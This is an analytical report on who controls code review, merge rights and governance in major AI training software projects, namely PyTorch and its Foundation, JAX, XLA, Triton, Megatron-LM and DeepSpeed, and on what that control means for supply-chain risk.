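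The third file, CODEOWNERS, is easy to misread because many GitHub projects require changes to be approved by the owners it lists. PyTorch's version states that merges do not require their approval, and part of it exists only to notify reviewers. A tool that inferred merge rights from it would produce a plausible but wrong list. Likewise, marking somebody as emeritus on the maintainers page removes no permissions until someone also edits merge_rules.

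Administrators should be counted separately because they can bypass the bot. PyTorch's governance document makes the core maintainers administrators of its GitHub organisation, but this seemed less settled in the published minutes of a May 2025 meeting. Shulga argued that core maintainers needed administrator rights, while Chintala warned that a former maintainer might work against the project. He suggested emergency access for two designated members. An assessor should therefore ask for the actual list of administrators.

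### Maintainers of the parts that a training run needs

One advantage of the page over merge_rules is that it separates active maintainers from emeritus ones. The table compares the list in PyTorch 2.6's source code, from early 2025, with the maintainers page of PyTorch (2026), updated in June.

| Part of PyTorch | Early 2025: active / emeritus | June 2026: active / emeritus |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed training | 6 / 11 | 9 / 11 |
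| Autograd (computes gradients) | 3 / 1 | – |
| TorchDynamo | 3 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| PT2 Dispatcher (includes AOT Autograd) | 4 / 0 | – |
| TorchInductor | 5 / 0 | – |
| Cudagraph Tree (replays recorded sequences of GPU work) | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| CUDA | 4 / 2 | – |
| Build and CI | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 |

The dashes do not mean that these modules have no maintainers. Text copies of the 2026 page omit the names under several headings, including autograd and CUDA, so a program reading one could wrongly report that nobody maintains PyTorch's gradient code. The source file is safer to count from, though the 2.6 version is nearly two years old.

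Adding up a column overstates the number of people, because some are counted more than once. The early 2025 figures add up to 31 active places, filled by 24 people. Yang held four of them, in autograd, TorchDynamo, the dispatcher and CUDA, and was also a core maintainer. If he had left, half of the modules in the table would have lost a reviewer.

Distributed training has the most active maintainers and also the highest turnover. Between the two lists, Wanchao Liang became emeritus, Junjie Wang returned from emeritus status, and three people joined. Ke Wen was emeritus when PyTorch updated the page in March 2026 and active again by June. Over the same period, the number of active maintainers rose from seven to nine, so a bus factor calculated in March would have been almost a quarter lower. The eleven emeritus maintainers outnumber the active ones, so many of the people who once knew this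 code best may no longer review changes to it.

Several modules had only emeritus maintainers in June 2026: sparse matrices, nested tensors (batches of items with different lengths), Fourier transforms, and support for Windows and PowerPC processors. Nested tensors had five active maintainers in version 2.6, and all five have since stepped back. Typical language-model training relies little on any of these modules. Multiprocessing matters more because PyTorch's data loader uses it to run several worker processes at once. It had no active maintainer in version 2.6, but Desmaison now maintains it.

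A module without an active maintainer can still change, since core maintainers can approve changes to any file, but the person who approves a change may not know the code well. Approvers are also short of time, so evidently not everyone who can approve a change is available to do it. PyTorch's *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026) reports that submissions had risen sharply from both regular and new contributors, but merges had not kept pace. It attributes the gap to low-quality submissions and a repository that was "already review bound". In the second half of 2026, one topic on PyTorch's developer forum was about pull requests stuck for two months, and another was about reviewers who do not answer.

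### What commit statistics measure

Contributor statistics are easier to find than lists of approvers, but they mostly measure who wrote the code. Ecosyste.ms, a service that gathers data on open-source projects, counted 105,518 commits from 6,318 committers in PyTorch by mid-2026. It also publishes a "development distribution score", which is 1 minus the top committer's share of all commits, so a high score suggests widely shared work. The available figures for JAX and Triton come from older Ecosyste.ms snapshots, *google / jax* and *pytorch-triton*.

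| Project | Commits | Committers or authors | Score | Top committer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 105,518 | 6,318 | 0.949 | 5% |
| JAX | 13,340 | 663 | 0.835 | 17% |
| Triton | 2,415 | 330 | 0.797 | 20% |

PyTorch's top committer is the merge bot, with 5,334 commits, so PyTorch's score mostly reflects how often the project used the bot under that name. The score therefore isn't good evidence that PyTorch depends far less on one person than Triton does. It also doesn't measure who employs the contributors. JAX would have the same score whether all of its 663 authors worked at Google or none did.

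The same person can also appear under several email addresses. In the PyTorch data, Edward Yang has two, with 1,925 and 1,352 commits, and Shulga has three, with 2,870 in total. A program that treats each address as a person will count too many people and understate how concentrated the commits are. Addresses are a poor guide to employers too. A commit keeps the address its author used at the time, so Chintala's work from his years at Meta will still look like Meta's. Many engineers use a personal address, which doesn't identify their employer.

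Statistics on pull requests can be even less accurate. Ecosyste.ms records 44,850 pull requests to PyTorch and counts only 623 of them, about 1%, as merged, yet 18,337 have the label "Merged". This is probably because PyTorch's bot adds the code to the main branch itself and then closes the pull request, so GitHub does not register a merge. The label also misses some merges, because PyTorch's automation apparently stopped applying it for a while around February 2022. Ecosyste.ms's data are also incomplete. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and PyTorch's had passed 188,000 by July 2026, about three times the number of issues and pull requests that Ecosyste.ms had recorded.

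Changes that start inside a company are the hardest to count. In the Ecosyste.ms data, 4,874 pull requests have the label "fb-exported", which marks code exported from Meta's internal repository. Colleagues may have discussed these changes at length inside Meta, leaving little trace on GitHub. Changes merged through GitHub have a line that starts "Approved by", but the commit that added the metamates group came through Meta's system and has "Reviewed By" and an internal reference number instead. A script that searches only for "Approved by" would miss the internal approvals and understate Meta's share. Similarly, JAX changes imported from Google can appear under a collective name instead of an engineer's.

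For step 2, the best public record is the approval lines in the commit messages, in both formats, matched to people and grouped by module. These lines show that somebody approved a change, but not that they read it. PyTorch's pull requests averaged 3.9 comments over the past year, but often at least one is a command to the merge bot. A better test of whether reviewers read a change is to compare its size with the time between its last edit and its approval. A reviewer who approves two thousand lines of GPU code within three minutes of the last edit has almost certainly not checked them, unless they had already read the code elsewhere.

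These statistics are even less useful for Nvidia's NCCL and CUTLASS, a collection of templates for writing fast matrix kernels. Both are in Nvidia's GitHub account. If only Nvidia employees can merge changes there, as is usual for a company's own repository, the Herfindahl index for merge rights is 1 no matter how many outsiders contribute code. The bus factor would be useful, but Nvidia would have to supply it, because public commits do not show how many of its engineers understand the code.

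FlashAttention raises the opposite worry. The project belongs to the GitHub account of a research group led by the method's creator, Tri Dao, rather than to a large company with its own reviewers. An assessor should first find out how many people besides Dao can review changes to its GPU kernels and publish a release.

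## Who governs PyTorch

PyTorch has two separate governing structures. The PyTorch Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation, collects fees from member companies and spends them on items such as test servers, conferences and training courses. The maintainers, who take part as individuals, decide what goes into the code. Companies pay the fees and employ many of the maintainers, but a seat on the Foundation's board doesn't include the right to merge code.

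The division dates from September 2022, when Meta moved the project to the new Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) lists AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia as members of the first board. Meta promised that the move would not change the code or the technical governance, and that maintainers and contributors would still determine releases and features. Meta was therefore sharing control of the money and the brand, while the same people continued to approve changes to the code.

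### Members, money and the board

The Foundation last amended its charter on 1 January 2026. The text, which is part of the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, sets out four classes of member:

| Class | Annual fee | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, with a two-year commitment | One for each member |
| Gold | $150,000 | One for every three members, and at least one |
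| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the number of employees | One for every ten members, at least one and at most three |
| Associate (nonprofits) | None | One for the whole class, if the board allows it |

Each representative on the board has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. A company and its subsidiaries count as one member, so Meta can't gain a second seat through a subsidiary. Gold and Silver members only nominate candidates for their seats, and the sitting board chooses among the nominees. This gives the Platinum members, who appoint their own representatives, a large say in who joins them.

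The PyTorch Foundation's board approves the annual budget, elects the officers and looks after the trademarks. It may not commit more money than the PyTorch Foundation has raised, and the Linux Foundation holds that money and has final authority over its use. The charter excludes the board from the technical management of PyTorch, including the rules for contributions, the procedures for adding or removing maintainers, and the choice of licence.

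A Technical Advisory Council coordinates work between the Foundation's projects and recommends how the board should divide resources among them. Each Platinum member appoints one person to it, the Gold members elect theirs, and each participating project sends one. The council's chair also sits on the governing board. In February 2026 the chair was Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of Lightning AI.

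In February 2026, the PyTorch Foundation listed five working groups: test servers, use of several cloud providers, the wider ecosystem, accelerators, and security (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). By April it had a sixth, for outreach to universities and open-source offices, according to White's *CTO Keynote*. The Foundation had 33 members in February. In October it announced nine more, including the cloud companies Nebius and Nscale and the retail-software company Shopify as Platinum members, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Announcements*. At the listed fee, those three together pay just over $1 million a year.

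The Foundation began with one project and now hosts six: PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed, Ray (which spreads Python programs over many machines), Helion (a language for writing kernels) and Safetensors (a file format for model weights). According to the PyTorch Foundation, a hosted project keeps its maintainers but transfers its assets to the Linux Foundation and adopts open governance. The Foundation also promotes an "ecosystem" of more than 100 other projects, which it does not govern. A company's use of an ecosystem project therefore does not show that anyone independent oversees the project.

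Mark Collier, who had founded the cloud-software project OpenStack, replaced Matt White as the Foundation's executive director on 11 February 2026, and White became its chief technology officer. Collier is responsible for finances, staff, events and membership. He can affect how many test servers PyTorch has, but his position doesn't let him approve changes to the code.

### How the maintainers decide

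PyTorch's undated technical rules describe a hierarchy of contributors, module maintainers, core maintainers and one lead core maintainer. PyTorch reserves no places for companies and sets no term limits. It says it keeps technical governance separate from the Foundation so that no person or company can "buy their way into" technical decisions. In the spring of 2026, the maintainers page still called the lead a "BDFL", open-source slang for "benevolent dictator for life". The label was gone by June, but the hierarchy was the same.

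The table combines these rules with the charter.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Merge an ordinary change | One maintainer of the module, or a core maintainer |
| Merge a substantial change, such as a new feature or a break with older versions | The same people, after discussion in a public GitHub issue |
| Add or remove a module | The core maintainers |
| Appoint a module maintainer | The module's maintainers, or the core maintainers if the module has no procedure |
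| Appoint a core maintainer | The lead core maintainer |
| Remove a module or core maintainer | The core maintainers, except anyone with a conflict of interest |
| Remove the lead core maintainer | 75% of the core maintainers, or four-fifths of the Foundation's board |
| Publish a release | No written rule; the maintainers in practice |
| Approve the Foundation's budget | The governing board |

An ordinary change needs only one approval. Under the rules, approval from an expert in the area is strongly preferred, and an expert who was not consulted may revert the change afterwards. Core maintainers who veto a decision by a module's maintainers are supposed to give their reasons in public.

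The project's May playbook for AI coding (PyTorch, 2026) proposes giving experts more control over changes. During a waiting period, a change could merge only if the owner of that code had endorsed it. After that, a normal review would be enough, so an absent owner could not block work forever.

A maintainer can merge a change that has failed tests after deciding that the failures don't matter. *mergedog*, by Edward Yang (ezyang, 2026), describes a change from an outside contributor that had failed seven checks. An AI model attributed the failures to network trouble, a test that timed out, and a test known to be unreliable. Yang agreed and forced the merge. He was probably right, but the safeguard in such cases is the maintainer's judgement rather than the tests.

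The core maintainers' discussions are the best evidence of who is in charge of releases. In May 2025 they considered a complaint that version 2.7 had made something ten times slower. Hugging Face, which publishes widely used model libraries, had reportedly gone back to an earlier version as a result. The minutes suggest that people at Hugging Face had noticed the problem before the release but had not reported it clearly. The core maintainers decided to pick important outside programs and coordinate with their developers while a release candidate was available. None of this went to the Foundation's board, and under the charter it had no reason to. The same is true of version 2.15, released on 28 October 2026, which made a rewritten connection to NCCL the default. Such a change can affect any large training run on Nvidia's chips.

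### Becoming a maintainer, and being removed

Each module can set its own standard for new maintainers. The one for Build and CI deserves attention because this module covers the test servers and the machinery that produces releases. Under the rules that PyTorch published on 11 May 2026, a candidate must:

- have merged at least six commits in the relevant part of the repository, at least one of them in the past six months;
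- open a pull request that adds their name to the list of maintainers and to merge_rules;
- wait at least two business days before it merges;
- receive at least three more votes for than against from current maintainers, with no objections.

When there are five active maintainers, three can admit a sixth if the other two stay silent. A single objection keeps a candidate out. The rules don't mention the candidate's employer or identity, which matters for whether an attacker could join. They also set no minimum size for the six commits, although current maintainers can vote against someone whose commits were trivial.

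If a module has no procedure of its own, anyone can nominate a maintainer to the core maintainers through an online form. This route was not working well in early 2025. Chris Gottbrath, who ran the May meeting, had twice asked the Foundation for submissions and received none. He had also submitted a test nomination that never reached him, and he wasn't sure the Foundation's staff knew where the form stored its data. Attendees asked him to replace the form with one that the maintainers controlled. By August, the agenda included a nomination for a maintainer of PyTorch's torchtune library.

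Anyone in the community can also propose removing a maintainer. The accepted grounds are inactivity, views that now conflict with the project's direction, bad conduct, and conflicts of interest such as family or romantic relationships. They do not include working for a company that competes with other PyTorch users.

The lead breaks deadlocks among the core maintainers and has the final decision on new members, so he appoints the people who could later remove him. Removing him takes 75% of the core maintainers, or seven of the nine. If Horace He still works at Thinking Machines Lab, Meta employs between four and six of them, too few to remove a lead on their own. But three votes are enough to prevent a removal, so Meta's employees could protect a lead if they voted together.

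The text is also inconsistent about who can remove an ordinary core maintainer. One passage makes the lead responsible, while another gives the decision to the core maintainers as a group. This would matter mainly in a serious dispute, when each side could cite a passage in its favour.

The maintainers can rewrite these rules because they are stored in a file in PyTorch's repository. In 2022, for example, they revised the governance process through a pull request with two approvals, according to PyTorch.

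### The board's power over the lead

The charter has an important exception to the separation between business and technical governance. It makes the governing board responsible for "any removal or replacement" of PyTorch's lead maintainer, by a vote of at least four-fifths. PyTorch's own rules mention only the vote of the core maintainers.

This gives the paying members an indirect way to influence the code. A large enough majority of the board could replace the lead, and the new lead could then appoint core maintainers, who can approve changes to any file. Meta has one vote on the board and could not block this alone. Such a takeover of PyTorch is unlikely, because the companies would need to agree almost unanimously and the existing maintainers could respond by leaving or starting a fork. Still, the charter does not fully support the promise that nobody can buy influence over technical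 decisions.

Replacing the lead takes four-fifths of the board, but two-thirds can amend the charter if the Linux Foundation approves. In principle, two-thirds of the board could therefore lower the threshold for replacing the lead, or delete the clause that keeps the board out of technical management. The Linux Foundation's approval is the main protection against either change.

It is unclear whether the board must also approve a change of lead that the maintainers themselves want. In the most recent change as of autumn 2026, Chintala announced that he wished to step down, and the core maintainers chose Desmaison on 2 May. PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change* mentions only their vote. Either the board approved the change separately, or both sides understand the clause to cover only a lead whom the board itself wants to remove. The second seems more likely, since a board vote on the leadership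 would have been worth mentioning.

### Does Meta still control PyTorch?

Meta, then called Facebook, once directly controlled PyTorch, because in 2021 only its employees could merge changes. Yang's blog post *The PyTorch open source process* (ezyang, 2021) explains that Facebook ran its own systems on the newest version of the code. A program copied every commit between GitHub and the company's internal repository, which had to stay in step. Merging a change on GitHub therefore also changed Facebook's internal code, which outsiders were not allowed to touch. Facebook had previously imported changes in large batches and found that very difficult.

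As a workaround, outside maintainers could leave a comment that alerted an on-duty engineer at Facebook, who merged the change for them. According to an archived PyTorch note, this engineer would do "only cursory review (as needed by Facebook)". PyTorch later reversed the order for the parts of the code covered by the first version of merge_rules, so that changes could merge on GitHub first and reach Meta's repository afterwards, as the project explained when it added the file.

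The FAQ attached to PyTorch's governance rules still includes the old rule that only Facebook employees can trigger the commit process, though this is no longer true. A user asked about the rule on PyTorch's forum in *Still Facebook employees only?* In a mid-2026 thread, *PR stuck since a month*, a maintainer told a contributor that merging is "self-service" through the bot once somebody has approved the change. The contributor still needed help because tests kept failing for reasons that seemed unrelated to his code.

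The PyTorch project reverts outside contributors' merged changes when they break Meta's internal code, which the contributors can't see. The May 2026 playbook describes these reverts as a big annoyance for them. Until now, Meta has shared what it could of the error message, and the contributor has had to work out the cause from that. The project plans to have an AI agent write a small public test that reproduces the failure, with a check to keep Meta's secrets from leaking.

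In August 2022, PyTorch also restricted the bot's revert command to Meta employees. If that restriction still applies, a maintainer outside Meta can approve a change and merge it but needs someone at Meta to undo it through the bot.

This lets Meta keep a change out by showing, or just stating, that it breaks internal software, but it doesn't let Meta put in a change that the maintainers reject. Other companies' training runs benefit because Meta's systems are in effect a very large additional test, and a fault they expose in time never reaches a release. But a company that needs a particular fix may have to wait because of a problem in Meta's internal software that it can't see.

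### Who pays for the work

Who employs the developers probably matters more than the tooling. In 2021 most of the full-time developers worked at Facebook, and its employees took turns sorting incoming bug reports and reverting changes that broke the main branch. Meta said in 2022 that it had committed hundreds of engineers to the framework. The core maintainers still include people with management roles there. The February 2026 announcement of the Foundation's new director quoted Joe Spisak and identified him as product director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. If Desmaison has stayed at Meta, the vote in May returned the lead to a Meta employee after someone at Thinking Machines Lab had held it for six months.

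A company that pays many of PyTorch's reviewers can influence the project by deciding which work gets done first, without ordering anyone to reject a change. Meta's PyTorch team, for instance, publishes its own roadmap for each half of the year. Because reviewers' time is scarce, changes that matter only to others may have to wait.

Employers also affect how maintainers work. Yang says his AI tool for merging outside contributions runs in a sandbox, which is convenient because his employer requires one on its laptops. The rule is harmless and probably good for security, but it came from the company rather than the project.

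Meta's share of the test servers is harder to judge. The Foundation named Meta, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia as companies whose engineers, hardware and expertise had been critical to its CI, but gave no amounts. If Meta stopped contributing, the project would lose some capacity, but the list doesn't show whether that would be a tenth or a half. The Foundation also wants to spread the work over more cloud providers.

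### What limits Meta

Chintala's departure is the best evidence that maintainer seats belong to individuals rather than their employers, because he kept his lead role after he left Meta. But there is no sign that Meta wanted him out, so his case doesn't show what would happen if the company and a maintainer were in open conflict. His new employer could also let him spend time on PyTorch. A maintainer whose next job left no time for it would keep the title but lose most of the influence.

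Other companies do a substantial part of the work. Yang's 2021 account lists nine that employed people specifically to work on PyTorch, including Nvidia, Intel, Microsoft, AMD and Google, and attributes 40% of commits to contributors outside the core team at Meta (then Facebook). That figure is nearly six years old, and it measures who wrote code, not who approved it. Still, it shows that Meta was not developing PyTorch alone even when only its employees could merge code.

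Ownership of PyTorch's GitHub organisation could matter more than any of these rules, because whoever controls the organisation can change everyone's permissions. The project was due to transfer it to the Linux Foundation in 2025. At the May 2025 meeting, Shulga wanted to delay the transfer by six months or a year because he thought the Linux Foundation was careless about whom it added to the repository. Desmaison wondered why anyone assumed that the Linux Foundation would never "go rogue". The organisation then contained about 110 repositories in very different states, half of them public. The group favoured letting companies keep ownership of existing projects at first, and giving them three years to move the projects elsewhere if they did not want to follow the Foundation's rules.

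The minutes show that the maintainers were at least as worried about the Linux Foundation's security practices as about Meta's influence. Handing the organisation to the foundation would make PyTorch less dependent on one company, but would also give powerful permissions to staff who know the project less well. Anyone assessing PyTorch would need to check who owns the organisation now.

The licence is the firmest limit on anyone's control of PyTorch. It is the three-clause BSD licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, even in closed products. Contributors keep the copyright in their own work and don't assign it to Meta or the Foundation. Just before the Foundation began, even a change approved by a core maintainer had to pass a "Facebook CLA Check", which tested whether the contributor had signed Meta's licence agreement, according to PyTorch's *[GHF][BE] Move merge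 rules to yaml*. But neither that agreement nor a change of licence could take back the code that users already have.

A company that dislikes a decision can therefore reverse it in its own fork the same day, but it must then reapply its change to each new upstream version, which takes more work as the two copies diverge. A public fork meant to replace PyTorch would be much more expensive because it would need its own reviewers and many GPU test machines. It would also need a new name, because the Linux Foundation controls the trademark. The largest AI developers could pay for such a fork if Meta or the board did something they could not accept. A university lab or small company would have to use whichever version the largest developers chose.

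## Projects run by one company: JAX, XLA, Triton, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed

PyTorch's written rules set some limits on Meta. In most of the other shared projects, one company's engineers lead the work and decide which outside contributions to accept. DeepSpeed began that way, but Microsoft has since handed it to a foundation.

| Project | Company that leads it | GitHub organisation | Who approves or merges changes |
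|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | Google | jax-ml, formerly google | JAX maintainers |
| XLA | Google | openxla | Google employees |
| Triton | OpenAI | triton-lang, formerly openai | Core maintainers and the maintainers of single modules |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | NVIDIA | Nvidia's review groups |
| DeepSpeed | None; formerly Microsoft | deepspeedai, formerly microsoft | Maintainers at several companies |

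Several of these projects have moved to GitHub organisations named after themselves. Such a move is weak evidence that control of a project has changed, as JAX shows.

### JAX

In September 2024, the JAX team moved its repository from Google's general GitHub account to jax-ml, an organisation the team had already run for several years. Announcing the move in *moving our GitHub repository to jax-ml*, froystig (2024) wrote that the team mainly wanted better testing, on self-hosted runners with more TPUs and GPUs, and planned no other changes to JAX's development.

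Outsiders who want to contribute code to JAX must sign Google's Contributor License Agreement. They or their employers keep the copyright and give Google permission to use and redistribute the code as part of the project. This reduces the risk of a dispute over who had the right to contribute the code. The agreement doesn't screen out malicious contributors, because an attacker can sign it too.

The pull request then goes through public tests on GitHub, and a person has to read and approve it. JAX bans AI agents from writing and submitting changes on their own. It also asks people who use AI tools not to send many changes in quick succession, because human reviewers can't keep up. After the review, a maintainer adds the label "pull ready", which starts a larger set of tests on GPUs and TPUs. Outsiders can't see the detailed results, so the maintainer has to tell the contributor what failed.

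Orbax, the library that saves checkpoints for JAX, uses the same label. According to Orbax's *How to Contribute*, automation then imports the pull request into Google's internal review system, where a team member reviews it. After Google's engineers approve and submit the change internally, GitHub merges the pull request automatically. JAX probably works the same way. If so, the authoritative copy is inside Google and the public repository follows it.

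Google also controls the packages. PyPI lists jax and jaxlib under Google's organisation, along with libtpu, which runs programs on TPUs, and the plugins for Nvidia's GPUs. The jax wheel contains only Python code. The jaxlib wheel is mostly C++ and includes XLA, so much of the code that a training run executes comes from jaxlib. Each jaxlib build uses a fixed version of XLA, which someone updates by hand when necessary. A fix to XLA therefore reaches users of the standard wheels only after someone updates that version and publishes a new jaxlib. Harmful changes are delayed in the same way, which leaves some time to catch them.

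Some users get JAX from a company other than Google. Nvidia's *JAX Release 26.07* describes a container image that combines JAX 0.10.2 with a build of XLA marked "internal". Anyone assessing a training run that used this image would have to ask Nvidia how its XLA differs from Google's. Developers can also avoid both companies' builds by following JAX's published instructions for compiling jaxlib with a modified copy of XLA.

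Google is unlikely to abandon JAX while it trains Gemini with it. Outside users have more reason to worry about the parts Google doesn't need, which can lose support even while JAX itself is doing well. Apple's plugin for running JAX on Apple chips is one example. According to a user's post on Apple's developer forum, *Is Jax for Apple Silicon is still supported*, JAX's maintainers closed all the open issues about the plugin in December 2025 because nobody was actively developing it.

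The frontier developers that use JAX have more to lose. In November 2025, Iyer and Kilaru named Anthropic, xAI and Apple as companies that build foundation models partly with JAX. Developers that run JAX on TPUs use the same combination as Google, so Google would notice most serious faults when training its own models. A company that runs JAX on Nvidia's GPUs depends more on Nvidia's engineers and on Google's willingness to merge their work.

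### XLA and OpenXLA

XLA began as Google's own compiler. OpenXLA's *RFC* (2022) proposed an independent community and a GitHub organisation in which hardware and software companies would develop XLA together. The project now has its own GitHub organisation, but Google still decides what code goes into the compiler.

After a reviewer approves a change on GitHub, Copybara, a Google tool that copies code between repositories, imports it into Google's internal review system. The tests there use code that belongs to Google and to other hardware vendors. The pull request shows whether the internal checks passed, and OpenXLA promises that a Google engineer will explain any failure. Changes by Google's own engineers pass review inside the company first, and Copybara then publishes them on GitHub.

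Only Google employees can trigger the final step in merging a change to XLA, according to OpenXLA's governance text. The text describes their work as "janitorial", which means making sure approved changes merge promptly. This understates their role, because a change that fails a test inside Google doesn't merge, and the contributor may be unable to see the code it broke. PyTorch contributors have the same problem with Meta's internal code, but they can merge first and argue about a revert afterwards.

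OpenXLA's governance text would have given XLA a structure much like PyTorch's, but with a one-year term for the lead maintainer. It was never finished, and several passages are still marked "TODO". OpenXLA now labels the text "effectively deprecated" and plans a shorter replacement. By April 2026, OpenXLA had also archived its community documents repository, making it read-only.

StableHLO, the format in which frameworks pass a model to the compiler, is a more open part of OpenXLA. Its main copy is on GitHub, and changes merge there directly. But Google's engineers took charge of its technical direction in 2022 as a temporary measure, and OpenXLA's *StableHLO Governance* still describes open governance as a future aim. By contrast, IREE, a related compiler that also started at Google, now belongs to LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation body for AI projects, and has its own technical steering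 committee.

Google has a faster review process for changes from XLA's partner companies. It has made selected engineers at these companies co-maintainers, who check their colleagues' changes before Google does but can't merge them. Google then aims to finish its own review within three business days for half of these changes, and within six for 95%. If it rejects a change, it must give the partner a written reason and, where possible, a small program that reproduces the failure.

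The reviewers are strict, partly because they have too much to do. They generally don't accept a change on the promise of a later fix, since the contributor may disappear once it has merged. This rule applies to Google employees too. It also makes it harder for an attacker to get an incomplete change accepted by promising to finish it.

Google's decisions about XLA affect its competitors' hardware too. OpenXLA quotes an Amazon vice president saying that the software for Amazon's Trainium chips relies on XLA. Amazon could keep its own copy if it disagreed with Google, but it would have to maintain a compiler that Google's engineers know better. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* still calls XLA "Google's domain specific compiler", which is fair because Google runs the project.

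### Triton

Triton has moved from OpenAI's GitHub account to the triton-lang organisation, but OpenAI still runs it in practice. PyTorch's *FBTriton Infra*, written by engineers at Meta, one of the compiler's largest users, describes Triton as "developed and maintained by OpenAI".

In January 2025, Triton's *Governance Structure* named Philippe Tillet as lead maintainer and listed eight core maintainers. The lead confirms and removes the others and settles disagreements they can't resolve. The list doesn't give employers, but one of the eight, Thomas Raoux, works at OpenAI according to his author page on Nvidia's developer blog, where he has written about Triton on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

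Triton's core maintainers look after the code for Nvidia's GPUs themselves. The code for AMD's GPUs is in the same repository but has its own maintainer, Lei Zhang. Intel keeps its version in a separate repository, where Triton's governance rules don't apply, and says it times its releases to match those of Triton and PyTorch.

Outsiders can get a bug fix accepted into Triton if it is well made and comes with a small test. But the core maintainers use their "subjective judgment" on changes to Triton's design, and the project warns that outsiders will rarely succeed with these. Maintainers may also put their own work ahead of reviewing. A company that needs a new feature by a certain date therefore can't count on getting it into the public version.

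Meta keeps a fork of Triton called fbtriton, which it uses to train and run models across its services. The fork contains optimisations that Meta wants sooner than OpenAI would accept them, or that don't fit the structure of OpenAI's version. Nvidia and AMD work on it with Meta and have supplied machines for testing. Anyone can install it, so part of Triton's public development now happens outside OpenAI's control.

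Meta copies upstream changes into the fork one at a time instead of merging everything at intervals. An AI-based system checks whether each new change touches files or functions involved in a complicated change that is already waiting. If it does, the system puts the two in the same chain so that they arrive in the right order. Otherwise it classes the change as low-risk, meaning unlikely to conflict with Meta's own code, and merges it in a large bundle with others. A sabotaged change in a rarely modified part of the compiler could easily be classed as low-risk, and Meta would then have to catch it through testing.

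The fork has three levels of tests. Quick tests of single kernels run on every change. Tests that need more computing power, such as a training job on many GPUs, run periodically, and engineers can trace a drop in performance to the change that caused it. Production teams run their heaviest workloads only on request. Meta reports that a new version of LLVM, the compiler toolkit on which Triton depends, can slow training or slightly alter a model's results without producing an error. It also admits that a fault in its test system once skipped some quick tests without warning.

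Because TorchInductor relies on Triton, PyTorch won't cut a release branch until Triton has its own and PyTorch has switched to that version. Triton has published a release about every three months, including one on 2 June 2026, according to Release Alert's *triton-lang/triton*. If OpenAI's engineers skipped a release, PyTorch would have to wait, change its rule or prepare the Triton release itself.

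PyTorch 2.13 gave TorchInductor another way to generate kernels, through Nvidia's kernel language CuTeDSL, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*. A developer that switches from Triton to CuTeDSL depends less on OpenAI but more on Nvidia.

If OpenAI lost interest in Triton, many engineers elsewhere would know the code, because Meta and Intel maintain their own versions and OpenXLA has a fork for use with XLA. But the companies would have difficulty agreeing on a common successor, since each fork serves its owner's needs. Until they agreed, PyTorch would have to choose one of the forks or take over the compiler itself.

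### Megatron-LM

Nvidia used to develop Megatron-LM in an internal repository and publish the resulting code. In December 2025 it moved all development and testing to GitHub, according to Nvidia's *Megatron-LM & Megatron Core*. The authoritative copy is now public but still in Nvidia's account.

Nvidia uses a CODEOWNERS file to assign groups of expert reviewers to directories of the code. When an author marks a pull request as ready, GitHub notifies the groups responsible for the affected directories. These reviewers must approve the change, unlike the code owners in PyTorch. Changes to Megatron Core then go to two more groups for a final review, which Nvidia describes as fairly light. After that, any member of a group called mcore-engineers can merge the change, according to Nvidia's *How to Submit a PR*.

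Nvidia also has a development branch for experimental features, with looser requirements for accepting changes. A change needs approval from one code owner and one other person, who may delegate the review, and it must pass the automatic tests. Nvidia plans to give each experimental feature six months to become stable or be dropped. A developer that trains models with this branch gets new methods sooner, but fewer people have checked them and some may be removed during a long project.

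Outside contributors to Megatron-LM add a line to each commit certifying that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, rather than signing an agreement with Nvidia. They type the name and email address in that line themselves, so it helps settle copyright questions but is nearly useless for identifying an attacker.

Nvidia's *Contributing to Megatron-LM* promises outsiders a response within two business days, and the engineer on call is supposed to help them first. It also mentions a backlog of issues and pull requests that goes back years. Nvidia staff can message a reviewer privately or arrange a meeting to go through the code, so outsiders still can't read some of the discussion behind a merge, even though the review has moved to GitHub.

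Nvidia has good reasons to maintain Megatron-LM. It trains its own Nemotron models with the library, and customers who can train large models efficiently are likely to buy more GPUs. Because Nvidia profits from selling new GPUs, it has little incentive to tune the code for AMD's chips or to keep supporting its own older ones. Developers who use those chips will probably have to maintain their own forks eventually.

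### DeepSpeed after Microsoft

Microsoft handed over DeepSpeed in two steps. It first contributed the project to LF AI & Data, which accepted it for incubation, a stage for young projects. The code began to move from Microsoft's GitHub account to a new organisation, deepspeedai (LF AI & Data, *DeepSpeed Home*). On 7 May 2025, PyTorch Foundation (2025) announced that it had accepted DeepSpeed and vLLM as its first hosted projects after PyTorch.

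Some of DeepSpeed's developers changed employers at around the same time. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed* page listed Olatunji Ruwase as team lead in April 2025, and the Foundation's announcement in May called him the project lead. He has since become a principal engineer at Snowflake, a data-storage and analytics company, according to its page *Olatunji (Tunji) Ruwase*. By May 2026, Microsoft no longer listed him or his colleague Guanhua Wang, though it still listed several others.

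The commit record suggests that the work has moved with them. Navigara's page *DeepSpeed* (2026) attributes 33% of commits since January 2025 to Masahiro Tanaka, who signs many of his with an address at Anyscale, the company behind Ray. Other large changes come from Ruwase at Snowflake and Guokai Ma at Intel. The percentage is rough because Navigara, which sells statistics on software teams, counts only six engineers in total and has evidently left out occasional contributors.

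The instructions for AI coding tools also reflect the change. In 2026, *Remove Microsoft Corporation copyright from AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md*, by Zhipeng Wang and Ruwase, deleted Microsoft's name from the licence notice that these tools put at the top of new files. The edit doesn't alter the copyright in code that Microsoft's employees had already written.

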